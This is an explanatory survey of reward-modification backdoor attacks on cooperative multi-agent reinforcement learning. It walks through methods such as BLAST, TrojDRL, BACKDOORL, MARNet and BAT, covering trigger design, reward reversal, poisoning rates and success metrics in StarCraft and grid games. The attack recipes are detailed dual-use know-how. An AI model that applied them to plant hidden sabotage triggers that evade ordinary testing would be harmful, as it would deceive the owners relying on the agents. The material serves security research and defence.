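# Reward-modification backdoor attacks in cooperative reinforcement learning

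## Cooperative reinforcement learning and what a backdoor in it is

A backdoor attack on cooperative reinforcement learning plants hidden behaviour in a team of trained agents, so that the team performs normally until a chosen signal appears and then fails. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such an attack in the strategy game StarCraft II. Eight software agents, each commanding one marine, fought eight enemy marines and won 95.6% of their battles. The researchers then retrained only one of the eight agents. The altered team still won 93.7% of the time. But when an enemy marine in view of the retrained agent stepped west, east, west and east again at set distances, the team won only 3.1% of its battles. In the battles they examined, the retrained agent walked away from the fighting while staying in sight of its teammates. Some teammates moved out of position in response,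 and the others came under fire until the whole team was dead.

The planted behaviour is the *backdoor*, and the enemy's short series of moves is the *trigger*. The agent with the backdoor in its policy is the *backdoored agent*, and its teammates are *clean agents*. Nearly all the evidence about such attacks comes from simulated games like this one.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an *observation*, a list of numbers describing what it can detect, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, often by giving each possible action a probability. In the systems under attack, the policy is a neural network. The *return* is the sum of future rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0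 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, a reward twenty steps away keeps about 82% of its value. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the expected return. Rewards are the agent's only guide to what its designers want, so whoever controls them has considerable control over its behaviour.

### The formal setting

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents act at once, and the environment gives them all the same reward, called the *team reward*. Researchers usually describe the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. "Partially observable" means that no agent sees the whole state, and "decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own observations.

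The symbols below follow the attack papers. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, the set of simulated battles used in the examples.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example in SMAC |
|---|---|---|
| N = {1, …, n} | the agents | eight marines |
| S, with sₜ the state at step t | the full situation | position and health of every unit on the map |
| Oᵢ, with oᵢ,ₜ at step t | what agent i observes | units within its sight range |
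| Aᵢ, with aᵢ,ₜ at step t | what agent i can do | move in one of four directions, attack, stop |
| T | the probability of each next state, given sₜ and the joint action **a**ₜ of all agents | the game engine |
| R, with Rₜ at step t | the team reward | points for damage, kills and victory |
| γ | the discount factor | 0.99 |

An agent in SMAC sees nothing beyond a radius of nine, so it cannot tell whether an unseen teammate is out of range or dead. A good policy therefore depends on the agent's whole history of observations and actions, written τᵢ. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) notes that a policy which reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. But when policies use the history, the number of possible joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the length of the task, so practical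 methods settle for approximations.

The attackers change one entry in this list, the reward. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) splits it into Rᵇ for the backdoored agent, k, and Rᶜ for the clean agents, and Fang and colleagues kept that notation. Both papers still call the result a Dec-POMDP, but a Dec-POMDP requires all agents to have the same reward, so strictly it is a partially observable stochastic game. The mislabeling does not affect the experiments, but the distinction shows that the attack works by giving one agent different interests from the rest of the team during poisoned training. The description of the finished team does not reveal this difference.

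### Training together, acting alone

Most cooperative systems use centralised training with decentralised execution. Agents are trained in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. This helps an attacker because whoever runs the central training has access to everything, and no central controller compares the agents' choices after deployment.

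A single team reward doesn't show which agents earned it. If eight marines shoot and the battle goes well, the marine that wandered off receives the same reward as the rest. The attack experiments use three well-known algorithms that deal with this problem in different ways.

VDN, short for value-decomposition networks, gives each agent a function Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ) that scores each available action. It treats the value of the joint action as the sum of these scores:

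Q_tot(**τ**, **a**) = Q₁(τ₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, aₙ)

Training adjusts all the networks until the sum of their scores predicts the team's return. Each agent then picks its own highest-scoring action, and these separate choices also maximise the total because it is a sum. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) reports much better results from this method than from agents that learn separately from the team reward, or from one central learner that controls them all.

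QMIX replaces the sum with a small mixing network that can combine the scores in more complicated ways, depending on the full state. In *QMIX*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) required that ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0, so raising an agent's own score never lowers the team's. This is enough to keep the agents' separate choices consistent with the joint one. In a two-step test game, VDN learned a policy with a safe payoff of 7, while QMIX learned one with the best payoff, 8. QMIX still cannot exactly represent a task in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment.

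MAPPO, or multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, trains action probabilities directly. A central critic estimates how well the team should do from its current state. When the outcome is better than the estimate, the algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely, and it clips each update so that no probability changes too much at once. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found that this approach, with little tuning, matched competing methods on four cooperative benchmarks, including SMAC.

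All three algorithms discard the central part when training ends. VDN keeps a scoring network for each agent, QMIX drops its mixing network, and MAPPO drops its critic. In the standard SMAC set-up, the agents share one set of parameters. Fang and colleagues copied the trained clean network, retrained the copy for agent k, and froze the other agents' policies.

The networks in these experiments are also *recurrent*. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it with each observation, so the hidden state is a compressed record of the history. Samvelyan and colleagues compared QMIX agents with and without this memory. Memory made no difference to whether the agents could learn an easy map, but they needed it to learn the manoeuvre on a harder one, where three Stalkers must keep retreating from five Zealots for a hundred steps or more.

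The same memory allows a trigger that no single observation contains. The trigger in the opening example spans five steps. At each step the enemy marine stands at a plausible distance, and only the sequence is unusual. The hidden state presumably also has to record that the trigger occurred, because the backdoored agent keeps misbehaving for 20 more steps, the *attack period*, after the enemy marine has returned to ordinary play. The attack papers write the policy as π(aᵢ,ₜ | oᵢ,ₜ), which, read literally, depends only on the current observation and would rule out such a trigger. The trigger is possible because the networks they test have a recurrent layer.

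### SMAC and Pursuit

Each SMAC scenario is a battle between a team of learning agents and an army that follows hand-written rules. It ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat. In the version that Rashid and colleagues used, the team earns points for damage, 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for killing them all, and the total is scaled so that a perfect episode scores 20. A clean team's average of 19.55 is therefore close to the maximum.

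The opening example comes from 8m, a map with eight marines on each side, which Yu and colleagues also used. The map is not demanding, since Rashid and colleagues found that a fixed rule of attacking the nearest enemy until it dies wins there at a very high rate. Fang and colleagues also used two other maps, 3m and 2s3z. The SMAC paper's main list of fourteen scenarios leaves out 8m and 3m, and 2s3z is among the easiest on it. A collapse on 8m shows that one agent can wreck a simple tactic, but it gives less idea of how well the attack would work on maps that the learning algorithms find hard.

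*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) criticises SMAC because its observations contain no noise and its starting positions vary little. The trigger in the opening example requires an enemy to stand within a narrow band of distances for several steps in a row, which an agent with perfect readings can recognise easily. Noisy sensors would probably make the pattern harder to recognise, and the attacker would need wider bands, which ordinary play is more likely to satisfy by accident.

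Fang and colleagues also ran their attack in Pursuit, a grid game in which eight agents chase ten evaders. Agents that surround an evader together receive 5 points each. Touching an evader earns 0.01, and each step subtracts 0.01, so slow captures lower the score. The team reward is the average over the agents. Pursuit lets researchers see each agent's individual reward and check whether the attack also harms clean teammates. Fang and colleagues judged the attack in Pursuit by reward alone, without a winning rate.

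### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor has two aims. The altered policy should match the clean one when the trigger is absent, and switch to the attacker's behaviour when it is present. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, a paper on defences, put this in two lines. With πᵇ for the backdoored policy, πᶜ for the clean one, πᵗᵃʳ for the behaviour the attacker wants, and f for the operation that inserts the trigger into an input x, the aims are:

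πᵇ(· | x) ≈ πᶜ(· | x)

πᵇ(· | f(x)) ≈ πᵗᵃʳ(· | f(x))

The dot stands for the whole set of action probabilities. x can be one observation for an *instant* trigger, such as a coloured patch in the corner of an image, but it has to be the history for a *sequential* trigger like the marine's steps.

This definition needs care in two respects when the victim is a team. First, the attacker often has no particular πᵗᵃʳ in mind. In the opening example, the researchers rewarded harm to the team, and the agent learned to walk off without anyone specifying that it should. Second, the formula concerns one agent's action probabilities, while the attacker cares about how all eight agents perform. An agent could switch its behaviour perfectly whenever the trigger appeared and still not harm the team's performance, if its teammates compensated.

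The two aims also compete, since the same network parameters must serve both. The attacker balances them partly through the *poisoning rate*, the share of training episodes that contain the trigger and the modified rewards. The poisoning rate on 8m was 5%.

A backdoor attacker interferes with training, while some related attacks target a finished policy. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) classes backdoors as a training-time threat whose effects appear only at test time. An attacker who targets a finished policy might distort what a deployed agent observes, or take over one teammate and use it to mislead the others. These attacks exploit weaknesses the policies already have, whereas a backdoor creates a new one.

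Reward poisoning without a trigger also takes place in training, but it changes the agent's behaviour everywhere. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who alters rewards, within a budget, until the agent learns a policy of the attacker's choosing. They give exact conditions for when this is possible in linear Markov decision processes, a class of simplified environments, and show that some of these cannot be attacked on a small budget even if the learner takes no precautions. Teams of agents can also be poisoned. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack by Wu and colleagues on agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The attackers change the recorded rewards as little as they can while making the target policy the best choice for each agent, whatever the others do. Ordinary testing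 has a fair chance of exposing a bad policy produced this way, but a backdoored policy is built to pass that testing. The owner would have to come across the trigger or look inside the network to find anything wrong.

Several attack papers, including *BLAST*, use "reward hacking" to mean an attacker's rewriting of rewards. Most of the field uses the term differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, either because the reward states the goal poorly or because the environment has a loophole. In that case, the agent exploits the designers' mistake and nobody has tampered with anything. In a backdoor attack, the reward is exactly what a hostile author intended, so *reward modification* is a clearer name.

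### Two ways in

Yu et al. and Fang et al. consider the same two scenarios. In the first, a user who lacks the skill, simulator or computing power to train a team outsources the job to a platform, where the attacker works as a contractor. The user gets back a team that scores well in tests. In the second, the attacker is one of several participants in a shared system. She retrains a clean, already trained model and contributes it as a member of the team, which the papers call a hidden "traitor".

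In both scenarios, the papers assume that the attacker can alter some of the training data, including observations and rewards, but not the network's structure. However, the method also requires the clean teammates' trained policies and a simulator to run them in. A training contractor would normally have all of this, but a participant who supplies one agent might not, so the second scenario is less plausible without further assumptions. Some attacks from 2025 onward don't modify rewards.

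Someone must also perform the trigger. In StarCraft, an opposing player does this with a unit that the backdoored agent observes as a normal part of the game, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's computers once the team is in use. Both papers suggest that an attacker could do the same to connected vehicles by driving nearby, but their experiments involve only games.

### Four measures of success

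The "≈" in the definition does not specify how close is close enough. Fang and colleagues address this with four percentages, two measuring the attack's effect and two measuring its concealment. Each is the difference between the backdoored team's result and that of the original clean team playing without the trigger, divided by the clean team's result. In the same example, VDN on 8m, the clean team averages a reward of 19.55 per episode and wins 95.6% of its battles. The backdoored team averages 19.23 and wins 93.7% without the trigger, and averages 10.05 and wins 3.1% with it.

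| Measure | What it compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack effectiveness rate | episode reward, trigger present | (19.55 − 10.05) / 19.55 | 48.6% |
| Attack success rate | winning rate, trigger present | (95.6 − 3.1) / 95.6 | 96.8% |
| Clean performance variance rate | episode reward, trigger absent | (19.55 − 19.23) / 19.55 | 1.6% |
| Winning rate variance rate | winning rate, trigger absent | (95.6 − 93.7) / 95.6 | 2.0% |

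The attacker wants the first two to be high and the last two low. (The paper prints 96.7% for the attack success rate, probably because it started from unrounded figures.)

In the first two results, the team loses nearly every battle yet keeps half its reward, because SMAC awards points for damaging and killing enemies even in a defeat. A team that kills several enemies before it dies mainly misses out on the bonus for victory. The winning rate is therefore a better measure of whether the team fails at its task.

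None of the four measures includes the natural control, a clean team that faces the same enemy moves. The omission probably matters little on 8m, because an enemy marine that paces back and forth for several steps should, if anything, make the battle easier.

Comparisons between papers are riskier because the same names cover different quantities. Yu and colleagues define the clean performance variance rate by wins, while Fang and colleagues define it by episode reward. The 3.7% that the earlier paper reports for VDN on 8m is therefore comparable to the later paper's win-based 2.0%, not its reward-based 1.6%, and the improvement in concealment is smaller than the matching names suggest. The definition of "attack success rate" varies even more. *SleeperNets* (2024), which attacks single agents, defines it as the probability that the agent picks one particular action when the trigger is present.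 An agent could do that every time and still complete its task, so a 95% rate in that paper does not describe the same kind of damage as a 95% rate in a StarCraft battle.

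## 2019 to 2021: Changing the reward to tie an action to a trigger

The first backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning had a single agent as their victim, and the simplest of them tied one trigger to one action. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, attacked agents that learn to play Atari video games from the screen image. Their trigger was a grey square, three pixels by three, in the top left corner, where it doesn't interfere with play. During training, the attacker occasionally adds the square to the image and overwrites the reward that follows:

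r = +1 if the agent takes the target action, and −1 if it takes any other action

All other steps keep the game's own reward, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so the modified rewards never leave the normal range.

The −1 is essential because the victim learns by an actor-critic method, which raises or lowers an action's probability according to its *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions its policy would take there. If the attacker only gave +1, the critic would learn to value any screen with the grey square highly, whatever the agent did. V would rise along with Q, and the target action would have little advantage. Kiourti and colleagues tried this on Breakout and the attack failed. They also used the effect in an *untargeted* attack, which replaces the agent's action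 with a random one and gives +1 whenever the square is present. All actions then earn the same reward, so the agent learns to play almost at random when it sees the square.

The attacker needs very little poisoned data but has to spread it across training. In the 2020 conference version, Kiourti and colleagues altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, at regular intervals. When they put all 20,000 at the start, in the middle or at the end of training, the attack on Breakout failed. When they altered a million states, the agent didn't learn the game. The successfully backdoored agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time in all five games when the square was on the screen.

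The harm varied more between games than how reliably the agents took the action tied to the trigger. In Breakout, the backdoored agent lost a life after 24 steps on average, roughly the time the ball takes to return to the paddle, while a clean agent that saw the same square lasted 822 steps. In Crazy Climber, the backdoored agent lasted 423 steps and the clean agent 664, with standard deviations of nearly 480, so the backdoored agent did not clearly die sooner. But it gained no points in that time, while the clean agent gained 13,870.

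Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems*, object that this kind of reward only teaches the agent to depart from its normal behaviour, which may not make it fail the task. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, see an advantage in controlling a single action because the attacker can choose when it happens, for example making a car turn sharply when that would cause a collision. They call this an *action-level* backdoor, whereas a *policy-level* backdoor switches the agent to a different long-term objective. They also found that TrojDRL's fixed reward worked inconsistently across 38 backdoor tasks, a problem that several later papers address.

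### Reversing the reward

An attacker who only wants the agent to fail can instead reverse the environment's own reward, without specifying which actions the agent should take. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) did this with Atari Boxing in *The TrojAI Software Framework*. They trained an agent on ten copies of the game in parallel, eight clean and two containing a trigger, and multiplied the rewards in those two by −1. Ashcraft and Karra (2021) repeated the experiment with two other triggers in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. Their agents averaged a reward of 52 in clean games but lost heavily in triggered ones, averaging −66 with one trigger and −60 with the other.

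A small example shows how the two schemes differ. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, and ends after one step, so the value of an action is simply its reward. The environment returns 0.8 for *left* and 0.2 for *right*. The agent observes a single number b, the trigger bit, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. After enough training on both kinds of episode, the agent has learned these action values:

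| Situation | Q(b, left) | Q(b, right) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, either scheme | 0.8 | 0.2 | left |
| Trigger, fixed reward, target action *right* | −1 | 1 | right |
| Trigger, fixed reward, target action *left* | 1 | −1 | left |
| Trigger, reversed reward | −0.8 | −0.2 | right |

If the target is *left*, the backdoor works perfectly but does no damage. To cause harm with the fixed reward, the attacker has to know which action is harmful, and in a long game that changes from state to state. With the reversed reward, the attacker doesn't need to know this, because the worst action in the environment automatically gets the highest value. But the attacker gives up control over which action the agent takes. The incentive may also be weaker, since the two actions' values differ by 0.6 under the reversed reward and by 2 under the fixed reward. The 0.6 gap shrinks further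 if the two actions earn nearly the same reward in the environment.

One network can hold both behaviours because the trigger is part of its input. For the reversed reward, four numbers are enough:

Q(b, left) = 0.8 − 1.6b

Q(b, right) = 0.2 − 0.4b

When b = 0, the second terms are zero and only the clean values remain. The backdoor consists entirely of the weights −1.6 and −0.4. These weights have no effect in a clean episode, so the learning algorithm cannot correct them from clean episodes. Real networks are more complicated because they have to recognise the trigger from pixels or remember it from earlier steps.

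### A second goal in the same network

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, examined the inside of a network to see how it kept two behaviours separate. Their agent crosses a grid with holes in it and sees only the squares next to its own. Normally it earns +1 for reaching the user's destination in the top right corner. Once the trigger, a coloured patch, has appeared, it earns +1 for reaching the attacker's destination in the top left corner instead. In both cases it gets −1 for falling into a hole or arriving at the wrong place, so it still learns to avoid the holes after the trigger. Chen and colleagues describe the method as giving the agent the opposite of the environment's reward after the trigger, but a literal reversal would teach the agent to jump into a hole.

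The patch is visible for only one step, so the agent has to remember it. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps. Each training episode is either clean or triggered, and training favours whichever kind the agent currently handles worse. On a 19-by-19 grid with 19 holes, the backdoored agent reached the user's destination in 96.2% of trials without the trigger, compared with 99.5% for a clean agent. With the trigger, it reached the attacker's destination in 99.4% of trials.

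In the backdoored agent, the values of some memory cells shifted when the patch appeared and stayed shifted. When the researchers overwrote these values by hand, the agent changed its destination but still avoided holes just as well. These cells correspond to b in the example. The rest of the network evidently handled avoiding holes, which both goals required, and this may be why one network could learn both so easily. A network has to learn more when the reward is reversed, because losing a boxing match requires different moves from winning one.

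The same cells also caused a problem for the attacker. On an empty 23-by-23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's destination without having seen any patch, because an ordinary sequence of moves had shifted the cells. Yang and colleagues call this an unintentional trigger. Most such cases arose in grids quite unlike the 17-by-17 ones used in training, so an owner who tested the agent in unfamiliar conditions might notice that something was wrong, though the cause would not be obvious.

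### Triggers that occur naturally

Ashcraft and Karra called triggers like the grey square *simple* triggers, meaning patterns that the unmodified environment cannot produce. They distinguished these from *in-distribution* triggers, which the environment can produce, such as the enemy marine's steps in StarCraft. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Backdoors in DRL* that an attacker must insert a simple trigger somewhere between the sensor and the network, but only has to arrange the scene to present an in-distribution trigger.

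Ashcraft and Karra's main demonstration was LavaWorld, a grid in which the agent must reach a green square by passing through a gap in a line of lava. They added a second, shorter line of three lava squares. When the agent saw the two lines meet in a cross or a T, the only rewarded move was to step into one of the pattern's lava squares. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern, and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes when it saw it. Lava was present with or without the pattern, so the agent had to learn an arrangement of familiar objects. Ashcraft and colleagues later found that such triggers can be harder for agents to learn than artificial ones, but that basic poisoning methods can still plant them. They also concluded that changing the reward "seems to be mandatory", but some attacks from 2025 onward contradict this.

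### An opponent's behaviour as the trigger

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used another player's behaviour as the trigger, in attacks on agents that control simulated bodies in two-player contests. The attacker controls the victim's opponent and activates the backdoor by making it stand still for a few steps. The attacker has no other access to what the victim observes.

They began by training a policy that loses quickly. With the opponent's policy frozen, the contest becomes an ordinary single-agent problem, and the training maximises

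Σ γᵗ(c − Rₜ), where c < 0

−Rₜ is the reversed reward, and the constant c penalises every step before the defeat. A quick defeat matters because the victim's memory of the trigger fades. An agent that does nothing often loses slowly, because its motionless body can block the other player's path. The trained policies failed in 12% to 51% fewer steps than a dummy that took no action.

The researchers then wrote a program that follows the losing policy if the opponent has shown the trigger and a normal, winning policy otherwise. The program already behaves as the attacker wants, but anyone who inspects it will find the branch. They therefore recorded games played by the program and trained a single LSTM to imitate its actions, a method known as *behavioural cloning*. The recordings omit the flag that marks the trigger, so the network must learn to recognise the trigger from the opponent's movements.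 The reward modification affects only the losing policy, and the final network learns from the recorded games without receiving any rewards.

| Contest | Clean agent wins | Backdoored agent wins, no trigger | Backdoored agent wins, trigger | Fall caused by trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged "ants": first across its finish line wins | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 26.1 points |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 37.2 points |
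| You Shall Not Pass, humanoids: a runner tries to get past a blocker | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 32.9 points |
| Sumo, humanoids: touch the opponent and outlast it on your feet | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 17.2 points |

The paper reports these falls as "17% to 37%", meaning percentage points. Later cooperative papers calculate attack success relative to the clean agent's wins, and by that measure the falls range from 53% to 79%. The backdoor was well hidden in three contests, but in Sumo it lowered the agent's win rate by more than seven percentage points even without the trigger.

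In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, where the victim's win rate fell the most, its losses also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, while ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%. An opponent that stands still may reduce its own chance of winning. The experiments don't show how large this effect is, because no clean agent faced the motionless opponent.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by training the victim on 1,000 more normal games. Its winning rate against the trigger improved in three contests, rising from 23.8% to 39.0% for the ants, but fell from 9.9% to 5.0% in the fourth. They suspect that the agent keeps the losing policy because normal play seldom contains the trigger. The two-action example is consistent with this, since clean episodes don't change the trigger's weights.

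### From one victim to a team

These methods only partly carry over to cooperative teams. Chen and colleagues point out that *BACKDOORL* assumes the victim sees its opponent, whereas agents in a team often can't see one another. An adversary may therefore perform the trigger when no other agent can see it. In the example, the attacker then reverses the reward while the agent observes b = 0. If this happens in a fraction q of the episodes that look clean, the learned values for b = 0 shrink to 0.8(1 − 2q) and 0.2(1 − 2q). The agent's preference for the right action weakens as q grows and disappears at q = ½. The adversary could repeat the trigger until another agent sees it, but would then be easier to detect.

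The shared reward causes a different problem, because each agent's action has less effect on it. If eight agents each play the two-action game and receive the average of their rewards, one agent's switch from *left* to *right* changes the reward by 0.075 instead of 0.6. Its teammates' choices can easily hide such a small difference. Reversing the reward for all eight would restore the incentive to fail, but it would also put a backdoor in every agent, which Yu and colleagues consider resource-intensive and less stealthy.

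Teammates may also compensate for the backdoored agent. If the team earned 0.8 whenever at least seven of the eight agents chose *left*, a single agent choosing otherwise would not change the reward. Both of that agent's actions would have a reversed value of −0.8, so it would have no reason to prefer the harmful one. A marine that gets itself killed leaves seven others fighting, whereas an agent that falls over in a two-player contest has usually lost. Fang and colleagues argue that, because agents influence one another, earlier kinds of reward modification may affect only the backdoored agent.

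Ashcraft and Karra had already tested a small team, in a version of Pursuit with four pursuers and one evader. They retrained one pursuer to come within a step of completing the ring around the evader but penalised it for closing the ring, and it learned to hover one step away. However, they measured only the modified reward, not the team's results, and a team of four had no spare pursuer to take its place.

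Yu and colleagues ran a better test on the StarCraft map 8m. They retrained one marine with a reversed reward kept within the normal range, and froze its seven teammates much as Wang and colleagues had frozen the opponent. The attack success rate was 79.1% against VDN and 69.0% against QMIX. One agent trained this way can therefore do a lot of damage, though by these figures the team still won about 20% of its battles with VDN and 30% with QMIX after the trigger appeared.

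## 2021 to 2023: The first backdoors in cooperative teams

The first backdoor attacks on cooperative teams appeared in 2022 and 2023, and most put the backdoor in more than one agent. *MARNet*, by Yanjiao Chen, Zheng and Gong (2022), puts it in every agent. In BAT (Backdoor Attack on Teamwork), by a different group, Chen and colleagues, one agent deliberately sets off backdoors in all its teammates. *One4All*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), relies on one backdoored agent.

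| Attack | Who carries the backdoor | Trigger | Reward the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARNet | every agent, though only those that see the trigger misbehave | a change in the environment, such as a texture on the map | the team reward, to favour harmful actions by agents that saw the trigger |
| BAT | the teammates of one adversary agent | the adversary agent's own actions | the team reward, reversed after a trigger action |
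| One4All | one agent | a condition on distance | the backdoored agent's reward, to favour one chosen action |

### MARNet: the worst action for whoever sees the trigger

A trigger on the map may be visible to only some of the agents. For example, two marines out of eight might see a changed patch of ground. In MARNet, the attacker therefore overrides the actions of only the agents that observe the trigger during a poisoned training episode, and the others act as usual.

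The override picks the worst action according to an expert model, a policy that the attacker has trained beforehand. Unlike a fixed target action, the expert's choice can change from state to state. If the expert scores actions the way a VDN agent does, the choice for agent i is the action with the lowest score:

aᵢ = argminₐ Qᵢ(τᵢ, a)

In the two-action game, the expert would select *right*, the harmful action. A learner with a reversed reward has to discover this action by trial and error, whereas MARNet's agents take it from the first poisoned episode.

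However, "worst" has a narrow meaning here. An expert's score for an action estimates the outcome if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards, so taking the lowest-scoring action at every step does not necessarily lead to the worst outcome overall. For example, a marine might do the most harm by first walking somewhere its teammates will follow, even though that move would do little harm if the marine played well afterwards.

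Overriding the action is also not enough, because the agents learn from the reward that follows it. An attacker who uses the team reward to encourage harmful actions also affects agents that did nothing unusual. VDN shows why. It adjusts the agents' scores to reduce the squared error

L = (y − (Q₁ + … + Qₙ))²

where y is the return that the training data indicate. The derivative with respect to one agent's score is

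∂L/∂Qᵢ = −2(y − (Q₁ + … + Qₙ))

which is the same for every agent. Suppose the scores of eight agents add up to 0.8, and the attacker raises y to 1.6 to reward two agents that saw the trigger and acted badly. If one update closes the gap, each score rises by 0.1, including the scores of the six agents that saw nothing. Those six now overvalue whatever they happened to be doing. Over many episodes in which different agents see the trigger, training can gradually work out who earned the bonus, but in the meantime the errors interfere with ordinary play. Chen, Zheng and Gong designed their modified reward to favour the harmful actions of agents that saw the trigger while limiting its effect on the rest.

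The MARNet experiments covered three algorithms, VDN, QMIX and COMA. COMA, or counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, judges an agent's action by comparing its value with the average value of the agent's alternatives while the teammates' actions stay the same. The games were SMAC and Predator Prey, in which a team chases prey. Backdoor methods carried over from single-agent research seldom worked in these games, while MARNet cut the teams' utility by nearly 100%. A survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports a reduction of "up to 100%" and says that fine-tuning did not fully remove the attack's effect. When Yu and colleagues re-ran MARNet for *BehaviorGuard*, the team still won some games, but its winning rate fell from 99.1% to 21.9% with QMIX and from 95.1% to 35.7% with COMA.

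Chen and colleagues object that MARNet requires the attacker to modify the environment directly, which may be impractical once the team is in use. Fang and colleagues object that a backdoor in every agent, as in MARNet, takes a lot of resources to implant and is poorly concealed. They make the same criticism of a 2023 attack by Zhang, Liu and Chen on agents that manage radio spectrum, where the trigger is a signal in the spectrum.

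The objection that MARNet takes too many resources is weaker in SMAC's standard set-up, where the agents share one set of parameters and retraining the shared network changes all of them at once. It is stronger for an attacker who supplies one member of a team and cannot modify the others, because that attacker could not carry out MARNet at all.

### BAT: one agent that sets off its teammates

Chen and colleagues wanted a trigger that requires no tampering with the environment or any agent's sensors. In BAT, one team member, the *adversary agent*, supplies the trigger. It cooperates until it receives a one-bit signal, y, either in a message from the attacker or from an internal timer. It then performs *trigger actions* at moments it chooses, and the teammates that observe the effects start playing to lose. Without the signal, the adversary agent would always be free to trigger its teammates,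 so the team would fail every time and no user would deploy it.

Later papers are less clear about which agents carry the backdoor. Fang and colleagues describe BAT as an attack that targets "just one backdoor agent", but in the original paper the attacker trains all the teammates to fail after the trigger, so they carry backdoors too.

The attacker works as a contractor for a cloud platform that trains the team. She can change the team reward and the agents' actions during training, but she cannot rewrite observations at will or directly access the network parameters. Chen and colleagues therefore call the trained models "black-box" to her, but the method needs more access than that label suggests. The attacker adds an extra input and a second network to the adversary agent and decides which episodes go into each training update. These steps require control of the training program, even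 if she never reads the parameters.

#### Measuring what teammates notice

The main difficulty is that the adversary agent has to learn when its actions will change what its teammates observe, because trigger actions that no teammate notices spoil the training of normal play.

An attacker can measure how a trigger action affects teammates by trying it in the simulator, recording their next observations, then returning to the earlier state and trying a normal action instead. Chen and colleagues decided against this because returning to an earlier state complicates the simulation and may be impossible outside one, and because the comparison captures only the effect on the next step. An attack from 2024 does use such a rollback.

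They instead adapted *random network distillation*, which Burda and colleagues (2019) developed to encourage agents to explore. It uses two neural networks, called encoders, and in BAT each of them turns an observation into 64 numbers. One encoder, Ē, keeps its random starting parameters throughout. The other, E, learns to copy Ē's output on observations from *benign* episodes, those without a trigger action. The distance between the two outputs is the *observation-novelty reward*:

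r_obs(o) = ‖E(o) − Ē(o)‖

The distance is small for observations like those E was trained on, but usually larger for unfamiliar ones, because E has not been trained to match Ē on the unfamiliar ones.

For example, suppose an observation is two numbers, (x₁, x₂). The fixed encoder computes 3x₁ + 5x₂, and the trainable encoder starts as x₁ + x₂. If x₂ is always 0 in benign episodes, training raises the trainable encoder's first weight to 3 but never changes the second. After training, both encoders return 3 for (1, 0), so the novelty is 0. For (1, 1), the trainable encoder returns 4 and the fixed one returns 8, so the novelty is 4.

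The measure can also miss unfamiliar situations. If the benign episodes contained (1, 0) and (0, 1) but never (1, 1), the trainable encoder would learn both weights, and (1, 1) would have a novelty of 0 although no agent had seen that combination. In BAT, the trainable encoder has three layers and is not linear, so it may still make errors on new combinations. But the encoder it copies is a single linear layer, which is easy to imitate even on unfamiliar inputs. Both encoders also process one observation at a time, so familiar observations in an unusual order, like the enemy marine's steps in *BLAST*, would have no novelty.

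#### Deciding when to act

A separate network, the *trigger policy*, looks at the adversary agent's observation at each step and returns a decision dₜ, which is 1 for a trigger action and 0 otherwise. Its reward is the average novelty of what the n − 1 teammates see next, minus a price for acting:

rₜᵗʳⁱ = (1 / (n − 1)) Σₖ r_obs(oₖ,ₜ₊₁) − αdₜ

The sum runs over the teammates k and uses their observations at step t + 1, because an action cannot affect what they see at step t. Chen and colleagues set α to the mean novelty across the sampled episodes. The trigger policy maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so a trigger action is worthwhile only if the novelty it adds over all later steps exceeds the novelty of one average step.

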